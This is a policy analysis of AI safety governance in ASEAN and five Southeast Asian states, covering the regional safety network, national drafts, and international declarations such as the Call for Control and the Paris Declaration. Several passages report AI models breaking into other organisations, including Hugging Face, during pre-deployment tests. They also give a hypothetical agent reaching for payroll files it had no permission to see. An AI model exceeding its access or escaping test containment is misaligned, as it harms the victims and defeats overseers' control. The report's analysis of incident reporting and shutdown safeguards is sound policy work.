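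A committee of senior digital officials and a Working Group on AI Governance sit below the ministers. According to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the working group uses ASEAN's guides to adapt international principles, such as the OECD's, to Southeast Asia.

The ASEAN chair rotates every year, and the country holding it has a lot of influence over the agenda. It chooses a list of "priority economic deliverables" for its year. Malaysia put the AI safety network on its list for 2025. The Philippines had 19 deliverables for 2026, and the May summit statement (ASEAN, 2026) linked them to AI as a "transformative tool" for small businesses and health services. A government that cares about AI safety can therefore put it on the agenda for its year as chair, but the next chair chooses its own list.

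ASEAN can make binding agreements even though it decides by consensus. On 14 November 2026 its ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a treaty on digital trade that members had negotiated since 2023. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) reported that the treaty should enter into force in early 2027. Public descriptions of the treaty mention cooperation on AI but no duties for AI developers.

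ASEAN also has a binding treaty on a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The treaty makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and in the May statement ASEAN's members were still trying to get the nuclear powers to sign its protocol without reservations. They would be in a similar position on frontier AI. They could bind themselves fairly easily, since none of them builds the most dangerous models, but they would then have to ask for the cooperation of the countries where the developers are based.

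### The risks named in the guides and plans

The 2024 Guide on AI Governance and Ethics gives voluntary advice to organisations that design or use AI. It sets out seven principles and recommends more human involvement in a decision when mistakes are likely or serious. It does not treat frontier risks as a separate subject.

The 2025 expansion lists six risks of generative AI:

- mistakes, and users treating a machine as a person
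- false answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and other fraudulent or malicious activity
- infringement of intellectual property
- breaches of privacy and confidentiality
- the spread of biases in the training data

The third risk is a kind of misuse, though the examples are mostly crimes the region already suffers from. The expansion also groups its recommendations under much the same headings as Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI. One heading is research on safety and alignment, which is the closest the guides come to addressing loss of control. The recommendation to support research is useful, but it isn't binding and doesn't help a ministry decide what to do if a model escapes from a test environment.

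The Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 is meant to help governments apply the guides. In a Shanghai speech on 18 July, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) described the roadmap and the expanded guide as "practical tools to implement responsible AI practices". That phrase could cover tests for dangerous abilities, but Kao mentioned none.

The Digital Masterplan 2026–2030, which the ministers adopted in Hanoi, seems the most likely to influence national strategies. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said it would guide members as they updated their own digital strategies, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). He described the masterplan's vision as an "inclusive, trustworthy and innovative digital community". A government could fulfil that vision by improving broadband and reducing scams,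 without addressing risks from advanced AI.

| Text | Date | Risks or aims named | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Seven principles, including fairness, privacy, security and reliability | Not a separate subject |
| Expanded guide on generative AI | January 2025 | Six risks, including deepfakes, disinformation and fraud | Malicious use in general; alignment as a research subject |
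| Responsible AI Roadmap 2025–2030 | 2025 | Help with applying responsible AI practices | None in Kao's account |
| Digital Masterplan 2026–2030 | January 2026 | Inclusion, trust and innovation | None in Gobind's account |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed November 2026 | Digital trade; cooperation on AI | None in official descriptions |

At the Hanoi meeting the ministers also welcomed a guide to data centres, which Malaysia had initiated. Gobind presented it as a way to make data centres efficient, resilient and less harmful to the environment. Data centres also affect who can train powerful models in the region. Chinese engineers had reportedly trained AI models in Malaysia on export-restricted chips the year before. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, expects the region's data-centre capacity to triple between 2025 and 2030, Baharudin reported. A guide for the policymakers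 who oversee this growth would have been a natural place to cover what operators should know about customers who use very large amounts of computing power.

ASEAN officials have talked about more serious dangers than the guides cover. Bernama's *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative* reported Kao's July 2025 warning that autonomous agents lack ethical reasoning and are prone to manipulation and unintended harm. A year later, Kao told the Shanghai meeting of a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans".

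Kao much more likely meant this as a statement of values than as a position ASEAN's members have agreed on. AI already surpasses people at many tasks, and no ASEAN text defines the limit or makes anyone responsible for enforcing it. If the members had agreed to such a limit, their position would be more radical than almost any government's, because it would rule out superintelligence altogether.

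### What ASEAN AI Safe is for

ASEAN (2025) opened its declaration by reaffirming its members' interest in unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks". CADE, a civil society project, summarized the declaration in *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The summary lists the risks as misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity, but does not mention frontier models or loss of control. "Cross-border harms" could include an escaped model that attacks a bank in another country, but a reader in the region would probably think first of scam compounds.

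Neither this summary nor the Malaysian announcement defines AI safety. The best clue is how Malaysia introduced the idea. *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025), an article from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, reports that Gobind announced the network as a way of championing "AI deployment safety". Deployment is the stage at which an organisation puts a system to use. ISIS Malaysia describes an AI safety institute, by contrast, as a state-backed body that evaluates the most advanced models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a network concerned only with deployment would have missed them.

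According to CADE, the network's tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage different disciplines to work together and support national and regional safeguards. The declaration also names companies, universities and civil society groups as partners. These tasks could include work on frontier models. For example, Thai and Indonesian researchers could use the network to study whether a new model gives more dangerous answers in Thai than in English.

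The declaration gives the network no power to require anything, so the network could not, for example, demand a model from a developer or make a government report an accident. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* confirms that the declaration is voluntary and non-binding, and CADE adds that it respects national sovereignty.

The leaders also left the network's funding open, asking the digital ministers to find a "sustainable funding model", and there appears to be no public budget. ASEAN's secretariat relies on equal contributions from members, which keeps the total close to what the poorest can afford. The same arrangement could probably pay for workshops run by the network, but not for specialists who test frontier models. Money from Malaysia or from partners such as Japan could solve that problem, although the donor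 would then have more say over what the network studied.

### What the network had done by December 2026

According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), Malaysia was expected at the end of 2025 to submit detailed arrangements to the ministers in January 2026 and open a headquarters early that year. A dedicated secretariat would run the network, and a governing council of senior ASEAN officials would set its direction.

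In January Gobind confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration. The Star's report does not mention whether they also approved the detailed arrangements. In July, about nine months after the leaders adopted the declaration to establish the network, Kao said that it "will be formally established within this year".

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the secretariat had opened, and the network did not appear to have published a test, guideline or research plan, though some preparatory work may well have taken place in private. Other governments have already included the network in their plans. A joint ASEAN–Japan statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications names it as a channel for cooperation on AI safety.

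A slow start is normal for an organisation with eleven members and no settled budget, but this delay covered the months when AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. A working secretariat could at least have sent every member the same account of what had happened and which systems to check.

ASEAN has far more developed arrangements for natural disasters, including a coordination centre, a legally binding agreement, stand-by procedures and joint exercises. In May its leaders supported a new framework that would add scientific triggers for early action, pre-arranged stand-by mechanisms and accessible emergency finance. They wrote that climate disasters, biological emergencies and "cascading systemic disruptions" were combining into one risk environment. The last of these could easily include an AI-run attack that shut down several countries' power grids.

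So far, however, ASEAN has treated AI in this field as a tool for dealing with disasters. On 17 November it agreed with India to promote responsible AI for assessing risks, giving early warnings and coordinating the response, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). Neither text seems to cover disasters caused by AI. The disaster arrangements do show that members can prepare for an emergency together under consensus and non-interference when they take the danger seriously.

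### Malaysia's part

Malaysia proposed the network, led the study behind it and will host its secretariat. The Khazanah Research Institute in Kuala Lumpur (KRI, 2025) explains why the country might want a regional body. AI harms cross borders, as the scam industry has shown, and a bloc of 700 million people has more bargaining power with large states and technology companies than Malaysia has alone. KRI also wanted the region to have a voice in global discussions of AI safety, which richer countries tend to dominate.

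The bargaining argument is the most relevant to frontier models. A developer might refuse to show its test results to the government of one small country but agree if eleven governments made the same request. All eleven would have to agree on the request, though, and countries that are still working on basic internet access may not want to put much effort into it.

KRI also called for cooperation on incident monitoring and data sharing. CADE's summary of the declaration does not list either among the tasks, although "sharing knowledge" might cover them if read broadly.

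Malaysia is building institutions that the regional network could use. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in June that the National AI Office, which develops policy on AI governance, would become a permanent institution on 28 July. In November Gobind told parliament that the government was still developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The institute would research, test and assess AI safety risks and develop evaluation methods and standards for different sectors.

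An institute with that remit could test frontier models, though Gobind, the minister, did not say that it would. His example of a high-risk use was children who become emotionally dependent on AI companions. The government plans crisis protocols and mandatory responses for such cases, involving the health and family ministries. Specialists in child psychology and network security would need very different tests, and a new institute may not be able to afford both.

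Gobind also said that an AI Governance Bill would create a system for reporting incidents, so that officials could spot patterns and new weaknesses. If the bill covered developers' internal tests, officials could learn of an escaped model. They would not learn of one through a reporting form designed only for chatbot users, and probably not through Indonesia's draft complaint procedure.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, argued in Manila in November that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI is developed and governed, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Malaysia also called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on AI governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

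Cooperation with China makes sense because Chinese companies publish many of the models that Southeast Asian firms adapt. Prime Minister Anwar's point about corporations is harder to act on, because a government that cannot test a frontier model depends on its developer for information. The planned safety institute may therefore matter more than the speech.

Putting the regional secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would let it share staff and equipment with the national institute, but both could suffer the same delays. The national institute was still in development in November, ten months after Gobind confirmed that Kuala Lumpur would host the secretariat.

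### The November summit in Manila

The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026 and focused on getting more small businesses to use AI. The May statement welcomed a Philippine proposal for an "AI MSME Hub", which would help micro, small and medium enterprises use the technology (GMA News, *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs*, 2026). The main AI text planned for November was a leaders' declaration on using AI to help these businesses grow, together with an action plan.

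Kao said in July that this declaration would build AI skills and readiness among small firms, with support from public-private partnerships. That is a sensible goal, since the region's small firms may gain a lot from tools such as invoicing software. But ASEAN's agenda for the year was mostly about adoption, despite frequent news about models breaking into computer systems. The Philippines, as chair, had settled on that agenda before the July disclosures, and a chair can rarely rewrite its programme with four months left.

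Leaders met in Manila from 15 to 17 November. Xinhua did not mention in its reports of the opening and closing whether they adopted the declaration on small businesses, so its status is uncertain. At the opening, the leaders discussed topics including energy security, food security and economic cooperation. The clearest digital result was the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which the ministers had signed the day before. AI safety came up in speeches and in meetings with partners, including the one at which Indonesia's president called for human control of AI. None of this seems to have led to a joint ASEAN commitment on frontier models.

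### Singapore's plans for 2027

At the end of the summit, the Philippines handed the 2027 chairmanship to Singapore, which has chosen "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as its theme. Prime Minister Wong spoke of moving towards a single ASEAN market, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

Teo had set out the plans for AI in June. Singapore would promote AI use among small businesses, ease data flows, invest in shared language models and governance toolkits, and try to align members' approaches to AI governance. One existing model is SEA-LION, which Singapore trained on Southeast Asian languages and users have downloaded more than 200,000 times.

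These plans are also mainly about adoption, although the work on governance could be important for safety. Singapore's framework for AI agents already covers agents that exceed their authority and emergency shutdowns. If Singapore turned it into an ASEAN guide, governments with no text on agents could translate and adapt it. Singapore has not announced such a guide, but the timing would fit what happened with generative AI, where ASEAN's expansion came out seven months after Singapore's framework.

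Teo thinks it is unrealistic for most countries to own every layer of AI, from chips to applications. In Teo's view of "AI sovereignty", they should instead govern AI well and choose their own technology partners. This view is realistic for Laos and probably for Indonesia. But choosing between two foreign frontier models gives a government little control if nobody in the region can check what either can do.

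Singapore has some experience organising such checks. According to *Strengthening global AI safety*, Singapore ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make models fail, to test advanced models in the region's languages and against its values. Experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam took part, along with others from China, India, Japan and South Korea. The challenge did not need every ASEAN member to take part, and a few willing members could start a similar exercise on hacking or biological misuse without waiting for the rest, though it would need stricter security and rarer specialists.

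### Whether national drafts copy ASEAN's texts

Kao calls the 2024 guide a "baseline standard", which suggests that members start from it and add their own rules. Brunei did something like this with its draft national guide. But the dates rarely fit this sequence in the five countries compared here.

Singapore published its first AI governance framework in 2019, about five years before ASEAN's guide. The two share much of their advice, such as matching human involvement to the likelihood and severity of harm, so ASEAN borrowed from Singapore. Indonesia issued its circular on AI ethics in December 2023, two months before ministers adopted the ASEAN guide. Thailand published its generative AI guidelines in 2024, before ASEAN expanded its guide to cover the subject. Malaysia based its national guidelines on seven principles from its own 2021–2025 roadmap, according to KRI.

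Similar wording is weak evidence that national officials copied ASEAN's guide, because the OECD's principles influenced the guide and officials in Jakarta or Bangkok could read those principles for themselves.

When governments moved from guidelines to binding rules, they mostly looked outside the region for models. Vietnam's October 2025 drafts borrowed heavily from the EU, as did Thailand's early drafts. The EU's AI Act contains the definitions, duties, penalties and appeals procedure that a law needs. ASEAN's guides have none of these because they are advisory.

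The masterplan may have more effect because it is meant to guide new strategies, but it has existed only since January 2026. Singapore updated its national strategy four months later and left out the earlier reference to loss of control. Thailand's AI plan expires in 2027, and its replacement will be a better test of the masterplan's influence. If the replacement follows the masterplan closely and the masterplan doesn't address frontier risks, ASEAN's influence could grow without making Thailand better prepared for them.

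### Whether consensus holds bolder members back

ASEAN has no legal power to hold back governments that want to do more than the bloc has agreed. Its guides do not stop Thailand from licensing powerful models or the Philippines from requiring developers to report break-ins. Some people worry that governments will still be held back because ASEAN moves only as fast as its most reluctant member. That worry would be justified only if a government had given up a national rule to stay consistent with its neighbours.

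Vietnam is the most plausible case of ASEAN coordination shaping national policy, but the only public evidence is the timing. Vietnam's drafts of 6 and 10 October 2025 contained duties for powerful general-purpose models. ASEAN's leaders adopted their voluntary approach to AI safety on 26 October, and the duties had been removed by the time Vietnam's National Assembly voted on 10 December. Contemporary reports connected the cuts with the burden on foreign companies. Vietnam also kept the law binding, with provisions for incident reporting and recalls. It passed this law, the region's first on AI, six weeks after agreeing to a voluntary network, which suggests that it was not worried about departing from ASEAN's approach.

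Deciding by consensus probably weakens ASEAN's joint texts. A binding duty to report AI incidents would have needed agreement from governments that had no AI office to receive the reports. But the negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell whether any member asked for such a duty.

Singapore took its more ambitious ideas to the United Nations rather than ASEAN. In September 2026 its foreign minister proposed common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution there, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore probably chose the UN because its members include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based and which don't belong to ASEAN. The choice need not reflect frustration with ASEAN.

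### Members that went ahead

There is much better evidence that members act without waiting for ASEAN. Vietnam made its rules binding while the regional network was still a plan. Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January 2026, when ASEAN had no guidance on them. Thailand released a draft act in July, and Malaysia is preparing a bill.

The declaration on AI Safe encourages ASEAN members to develop national safeguards, so those that have done so have not defied ASEAN. Not all of them have moved towards stricter rules on frontier models. Vietnam's rules have more legal force than ASEAN's, but Vietnam removed its provisions on the most powerful models. Singapore has written more about how dangerous systems behave and has kept its advice voluntary.

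Separate national rules can also create duplicate paperwork for companies. Vietnam gives companies 72 hours to make a preliminary report on an urgent AI incident. Malaysia's bill would create its own reporting system, and Indonesia may do the same. If so, a company operating in all three countries would have to fill in different forms for the same incident, which is why KRI expects common standards to save businesses money.

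ASEAN's AI guides and its safety network do not oblige governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Suppose a model broke into a bank in Hanoi on a Monday and tried the same method on a bank in Kuala Lumpur that Thursday. Vietnam's ministry might have a report by then, and a warning from it could give the second bank time to fix the weakness. The two countries' cybersecurity teams might still share information informally.

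## What the five governments have said and signed abroad

The five governments have taken very different positions on AI outside ASEAN. Singapore has signed most of the major international texts on advanced AI since 2023. Indonesia and the Philippines signed the first of them, while Thailand and Vietnam may have signed none. These signatures are a poor basis for ranking how seriously each government takes the risks, because they also depend on who was invited and how the texts were worded.

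### Who signed what

The first global AI summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government, the countries there agreed that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems in controlling it. Computer Weekly's full list of signatories includes Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore. Thailand and Vietnam are not on the UK government's list of attendees.

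At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian signatory. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A "no" for Seoul in the table therefore refers only to the leaders' declaration.

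The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 had far more supporters. 88 countries and international organisations adopted the non-binding agreement on inclusive, human-centric AI (Fortune, 2026). The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* names Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore among them. Thailand seems not to have endorsed it, since the list of endorsers from the Embassy of India in Belgrade does not include it.

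| Text | Indonesia | Philippines | Singapore | Thailand | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; not at the summit | No; not at the summit |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Attended; signature not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
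| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Not confirmed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, at launch in September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (the "Paris Call"), November 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

The work Singapore presented at the 2025 Paris summit included a pilot scheme for testing generative AI applications and a joint testing report with Japan, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*.

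### What the Call for Control asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Lawrence Wong was the only Southeast Asian among them.

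The Call remained open to other leaders. By late October AsiaOne counted 22 countries and the European Commission. Two more countries may have joined by then, or AsiaOne may have mistaken the number of leaders for the number of countries. None of the other four governments appears to have joined.

The leaders made three requests, each to a different group:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
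2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

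An AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), made the Call sound stronger than it is by describing the leaders as urging binding safety measures. The only such measure in the Call is mandatory testing, and the leaders did not specify who would make it mandatory. A company cannot really impose a mandatory test on itself, so the word makes sense only if governments legislate. The leaders committed only to exploring the idea of an international institution.

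Singapore has no law requiring such tests, so Wong endorsed something abroad that the government does not require at home. Wong could reasonably reply that a testing duty works better if 20 countries adopt it together, because a developer can leave one small market much more easily than 20. That reply would be more convincing if Singapore had said it would legislate once others did.

The Call does not ask developers to contain models safely while they test them. Its signatories cited the summer's break-ins, but OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a test before deployment. A requirement to test before deployment would not have stopped them, and it might even lead to more such tests.

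The second request would help Southeast Asia most. If developers and testing institutes shared their results with every region, a ministry in Hanoi or Manila could learn what a new model can do without building its own laboratory. The four governments that stayed out would gain more from this than Singapore, which already has testers.

### Balakrishnan's speech at the United Nations

In a speech on 26 September, five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the clearest account of advanced AI risk by any of the five governments. He named three dangers: loss of control of autonomous systems, misuse by rogue actors to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and pervasive political, social and economic disruption (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

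This is more specific than anything in Singapore's domestic strategy. Balakrishnan also asked for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

Balakrishnan said it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, because two superpowers were competing and companies stood to make so much money. A year earlier, the Permanent Mission of Singapore to the United Nations (2025) had similarly told the Security Council that AI would be used "whether we like it or not" and that the real question was how to harness it for peace and security.

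The speech's main idea was a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty, like the UN's climate convention, in which states first agree on principles and institutions and leave the detailed duties for later. Balakrishnan said states should "explore all options", including a convention, which was more cautious than the headlines that described Singapore as proposing one.

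Almost every country could join the 1992 climate convention because it required so little at first. But the first binding targets for cutting emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. If an AI convention also took 13 years to produce a binding duty, the models it was written for would be out of use by then.

Balakrishnan also suggested an international institution for AI, and gave as examples the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The ITU helps countries agree on technical standards so that their networks can connect. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The function Balakrishnan described, setting common technical standards, resembles the ITU's work and is far easier to negotiate than inspections.

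An AI inspectorate would have a harder job than the IAEA, whose inspectors can weigh uranium, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in secret. AI inspectors would probably have to monitor the largest data centres instead, and most of those are in countries that have not signed the Call.

On 12 October, Prime Minister Wong said he wanted an independent watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements, Zaidi (2026) reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*. He was speaking at an event held by the Singaporean bank DBS, so this was a statement of what the government would like to see, not part of a negotiation.

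Singapore could gather support at the UN through the Forum of Small States. It convened the group more than 30 years ago, and the group still has about 108 members, as Singapore's digital minister told a UN panel in February (Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). That is more than half of the UN's membership. If those countries backed a convention, larger states would find it hard to ignore. But few frontier developers, if any, are based in small states, so a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

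### Wong's plan for sharing incident reports

Wong made a smaller and more practical proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting that Norway and Finland held for leaders interested in frontier AI safety. Under a pilot scheme, countries would share reports of serious AI incidents, as the aviation industry does with accidents and near misses.

AsiaOne reported that interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and the information to record for each. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports, and find out what goes wrong in practice. They would consider a wider framework only after that. Wong thought small groups of countries from different regions should lead on separate parts of the work and build on existing schemes.

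The reports would come from the governments and businesses that use AI as well as from its developers. They would include near misses that no law requires anyone to report. Suppose an AI agent at a hospital in Singapore tries to open payroll files it has no permission to see, and the hospital's software blocks it. Nobody is hurt, so the hospital has little reason to tell anyone. But if ten hospitals in four countries reported the same behaviour from agents built on the same model, the problem would clearly lie with the model.

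The pilot would be voluntary, and countries would respect security and commercial secrets when exchanging information, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). These conditions make the pilot easier to join, but they also let a company withhold its most embarrassing incidents, which are often the ones others most need to know about.

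Aviation is a good model, but Wong adopted only the voluntary part of it, in which pilots can report near misses. Governments also have to investigate serious accidents, whether or not the airline wants them to, and a voluntary AI scheme would have no equivalent investigator.

Reports from users would also miss some of the worst cases, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's models that two of the victims had not noticed. A scheme for frontier models therefore needs developers to report on their internal tests. Voluntary participation is least reliable for these reports, because a developer may lose customers by reporting honestly.

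Other governments have also been pressing developers for information. Two weeks before Wong's proposal, *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reported that countries had asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more transparency and faster reports when people use AI systems in cyberattacks, at a closed-door meeting beside a conference in Singapore. It was only a request, but both companies heard it in Singapore, which suggests that Singapore can get developers to listen.

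Norway and Finland did not adopt the pilot at the October meeting. In a joint statement, they promised talks among experts from interested countries on improving AI safety, but they set no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead. Vietnamese law already requires serious AI incidents to be reported within days, a requirement the pilot would need, but Vietnam's government has not joined the group that Wong was addressing.

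### What the other four have said

Among the other four governments, the best-known comparable statement is Indonesian President Prabowo's November call for human control of AI. It was a single remark that named no institution or test, so it is much less informative than Balakrishnan's 20-minute speech. The other governments' speeches at the UN may well contain similar remarks that went unreported, since newspapers rarely report more than a few lines of a speech from a country without a frontier developer.

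All four have also spoken through ASEAN, whose defence ministers issued a joint statement on cooperation on AI in defence. Singapore cited the statement and ASEAN's roadmap for responsible AI to the Security Council in 2025. This is evidence that the governments have discussed military AI together, which is a different problem from loss of control over a company's model.

The Philippines concentrated on fraud while it chaired ASEAN, when it had the most influence. At the November summit in Manila, ASEAN leaders adopted a Philippine-led declaration that seeks stronger safeguards against fraudulent recruitment. *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits* (Silvestre, 2026) reports that the declaration covers online job offers that lure people into trafficking and scam compounds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, also in Manila, urged ASEAN to widen access to AI's benefits. A Philippine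 diplomat could fairly say that the region and the UN were asking about fraud and access.

Indonesia has also had dealings with the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025 and wanted to base in Shanghai. CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (July 2026) links the organisation to the government's plans for an AI roadmap and ethics rules. It is unclear whether Indonesia has joined, intends to join or has only taken part in discussions.

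Membership would fit Indonesia's domestic policy. Indonesia's roadmap is mostly about adoption, and China has presented the organisation as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries as well as to coordinate AI governance. Joining would show that the government had a view on loss of control only if the organisation took up that subject and Indonesian officials worked on it.

The Chinese organisation could still be useful for safety. China was not among the Call's first signatories, but its officials take part in the organisation, so Indonesia could ask them there how Chinese developers tested the models that Indonesian firms adapt. Indonesia could also sign the Call while working with the organisation, which the Call's text does not rule out.

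### The Paris text that none of the five signed

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris that covers advanced AI in more detail than the Call. The text on the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) page names loss of control, along with misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

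The declaration partly fills the gap in the Call. Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. A shutdown mechanism might have limited the July break-ins if someone had noticed them in time. The signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

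Some of this would help countries that never signed, since a Thai official could read the published evaluations as easily as a French one. But early warnings about serious incidents would go through arrangements between the governments and companies involved, and a country outside them might hear of an incident late. Some of the wording is also loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse.

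Singapore's absence is surprising, because the declaration covers the same ground as Wong's proposals on testing and incident reports. Its AI Safety Institute has also worked for years with the network of testing bodies that the signatories want to use. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the institute took part in the network's first joint testing exercise in November 2024, with American and British partners. The government may have objected to the text, or it may not have helped draft it. Neither explanation would mean it had lost interest in the subject.

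### What a signature proves

Among these five countries, a government's signature abroad is a poor guide to what it has done at home. None of the three that signed at Bletchley has an AI law. Of the two that were absent, Vietnam has passed a law and Thailand has published a full draft, and the general wording of those two texts comes closest to binding frontier developers. Five cases are too few to show that signing declarations discourages legislation.

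One reason is that a foreign ministry or summit delegation can agree to a declaration in a few weeks without consulting the officials who write the national strategy, as may have happened in the Philippines.

Governments can also sign declarations without committing to much. Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, even though they disagree about much of AI policy. Fortune judged the summit strong on investment but weak on binding commitments. We can infer almost nothing about Indonesia's view of loss of control from its support for a text like that, because the government gave up nothing by agreeing.

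Missing signatures are even harder to interpret. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the early summits as club-based, and a government that did not attend the Bletchley summit could not sign its declaration. Only ten countries backed the Seoul leaders' declaration. Thailand's absence from both is therefore very weak evidence of the Thai government's opinions.

The Call for Control is a fairer test because any leader can still endorse it. But Britain, France and Japan were not among its first signatories, and all three signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. Britain has one of the world's leading institutes for testing frontier models, so indifference to the risk can't explain its absence from the Call. The Vietnamese or Indonesian government might likewise have stayed out for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as not wanting to join a mostly European initiative.

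Indonesia signed a statement at Bletchley agreeing that misuse of AI and problems controlling it could cause serious harm. Its ethics draft of January 2026 came more than two years later, yet seems to leave out frontier models. The officials who drafted it may not have known of these risks, but the government as a whole did, so ignorance does not explain the apparent omission.

Singapore's practical work matters more than what it has signed. Its officials have hosted scientists, tested AI agents and offered other governments a specific plan for sharing reports. This work took staff and money, which is good evidence that the government takes advanced AI seriously. It does not explain why Singapore's own AI frameworks remain voluntary when Balakrishnan told the UN that rules "do not stop us or slow us down".

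Domestic critics can also use these texts. An Indonesian legislator working on the AI bill proposed for 2027 could ask the ministry what it has done about control of frontier AI since Bletchley. A member of Singapore's parliament could ask which law will require the tests that Wong endorsed.

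## What countries that do not build frontier models can do

A legislator who wanted to turn those foreign promises into law would face the objection, which is right about only some policy tools, that rules made in Jakarta or Manila cannot change a model built in California. An importing country has almost no influence over how a developer trains a model, but it can decide how quickly its power companies must repair their software and who may rent the computers in its data centres. The case for putting present harms first depends on this objection, and the critics who speak of a blind spot mostly assume that it is wrong.

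### Why importers might have no leverage

A developer can leave a small market without losing much. If Thailand demanded a month of government testing before every release, OpenAI could release its models elsewhere, and some Thais would still use them through foreign accounts.

Even a well-connected government may not get access to a dangerous model. Singapore's digital ministry told parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Anthropic's Mythos and so could not test it (MDDI, 2026). The ministry knew of no local bank with access either. Indonesia and the Philippines would probably not have gained access either. An examiner who has ordinary access but suspects that a model conceals its abilities may also need its weights and training records, which developers guard closely.

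An agreement with one developer may not stay useful for long, because Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) expected open-source models to reach similar abilities within months. Once people can download such a model, governments have no supplier to negotiate with, and criminals can remove its safeguards.

Governments also want the companies' money and tools. CSIS lists a $1 billion Google data centre in Thailand and a $2.2 billion Microsoft investment in Malaysia, both from 2024. K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said in October that "we are all now dependent on these major tech companies", according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

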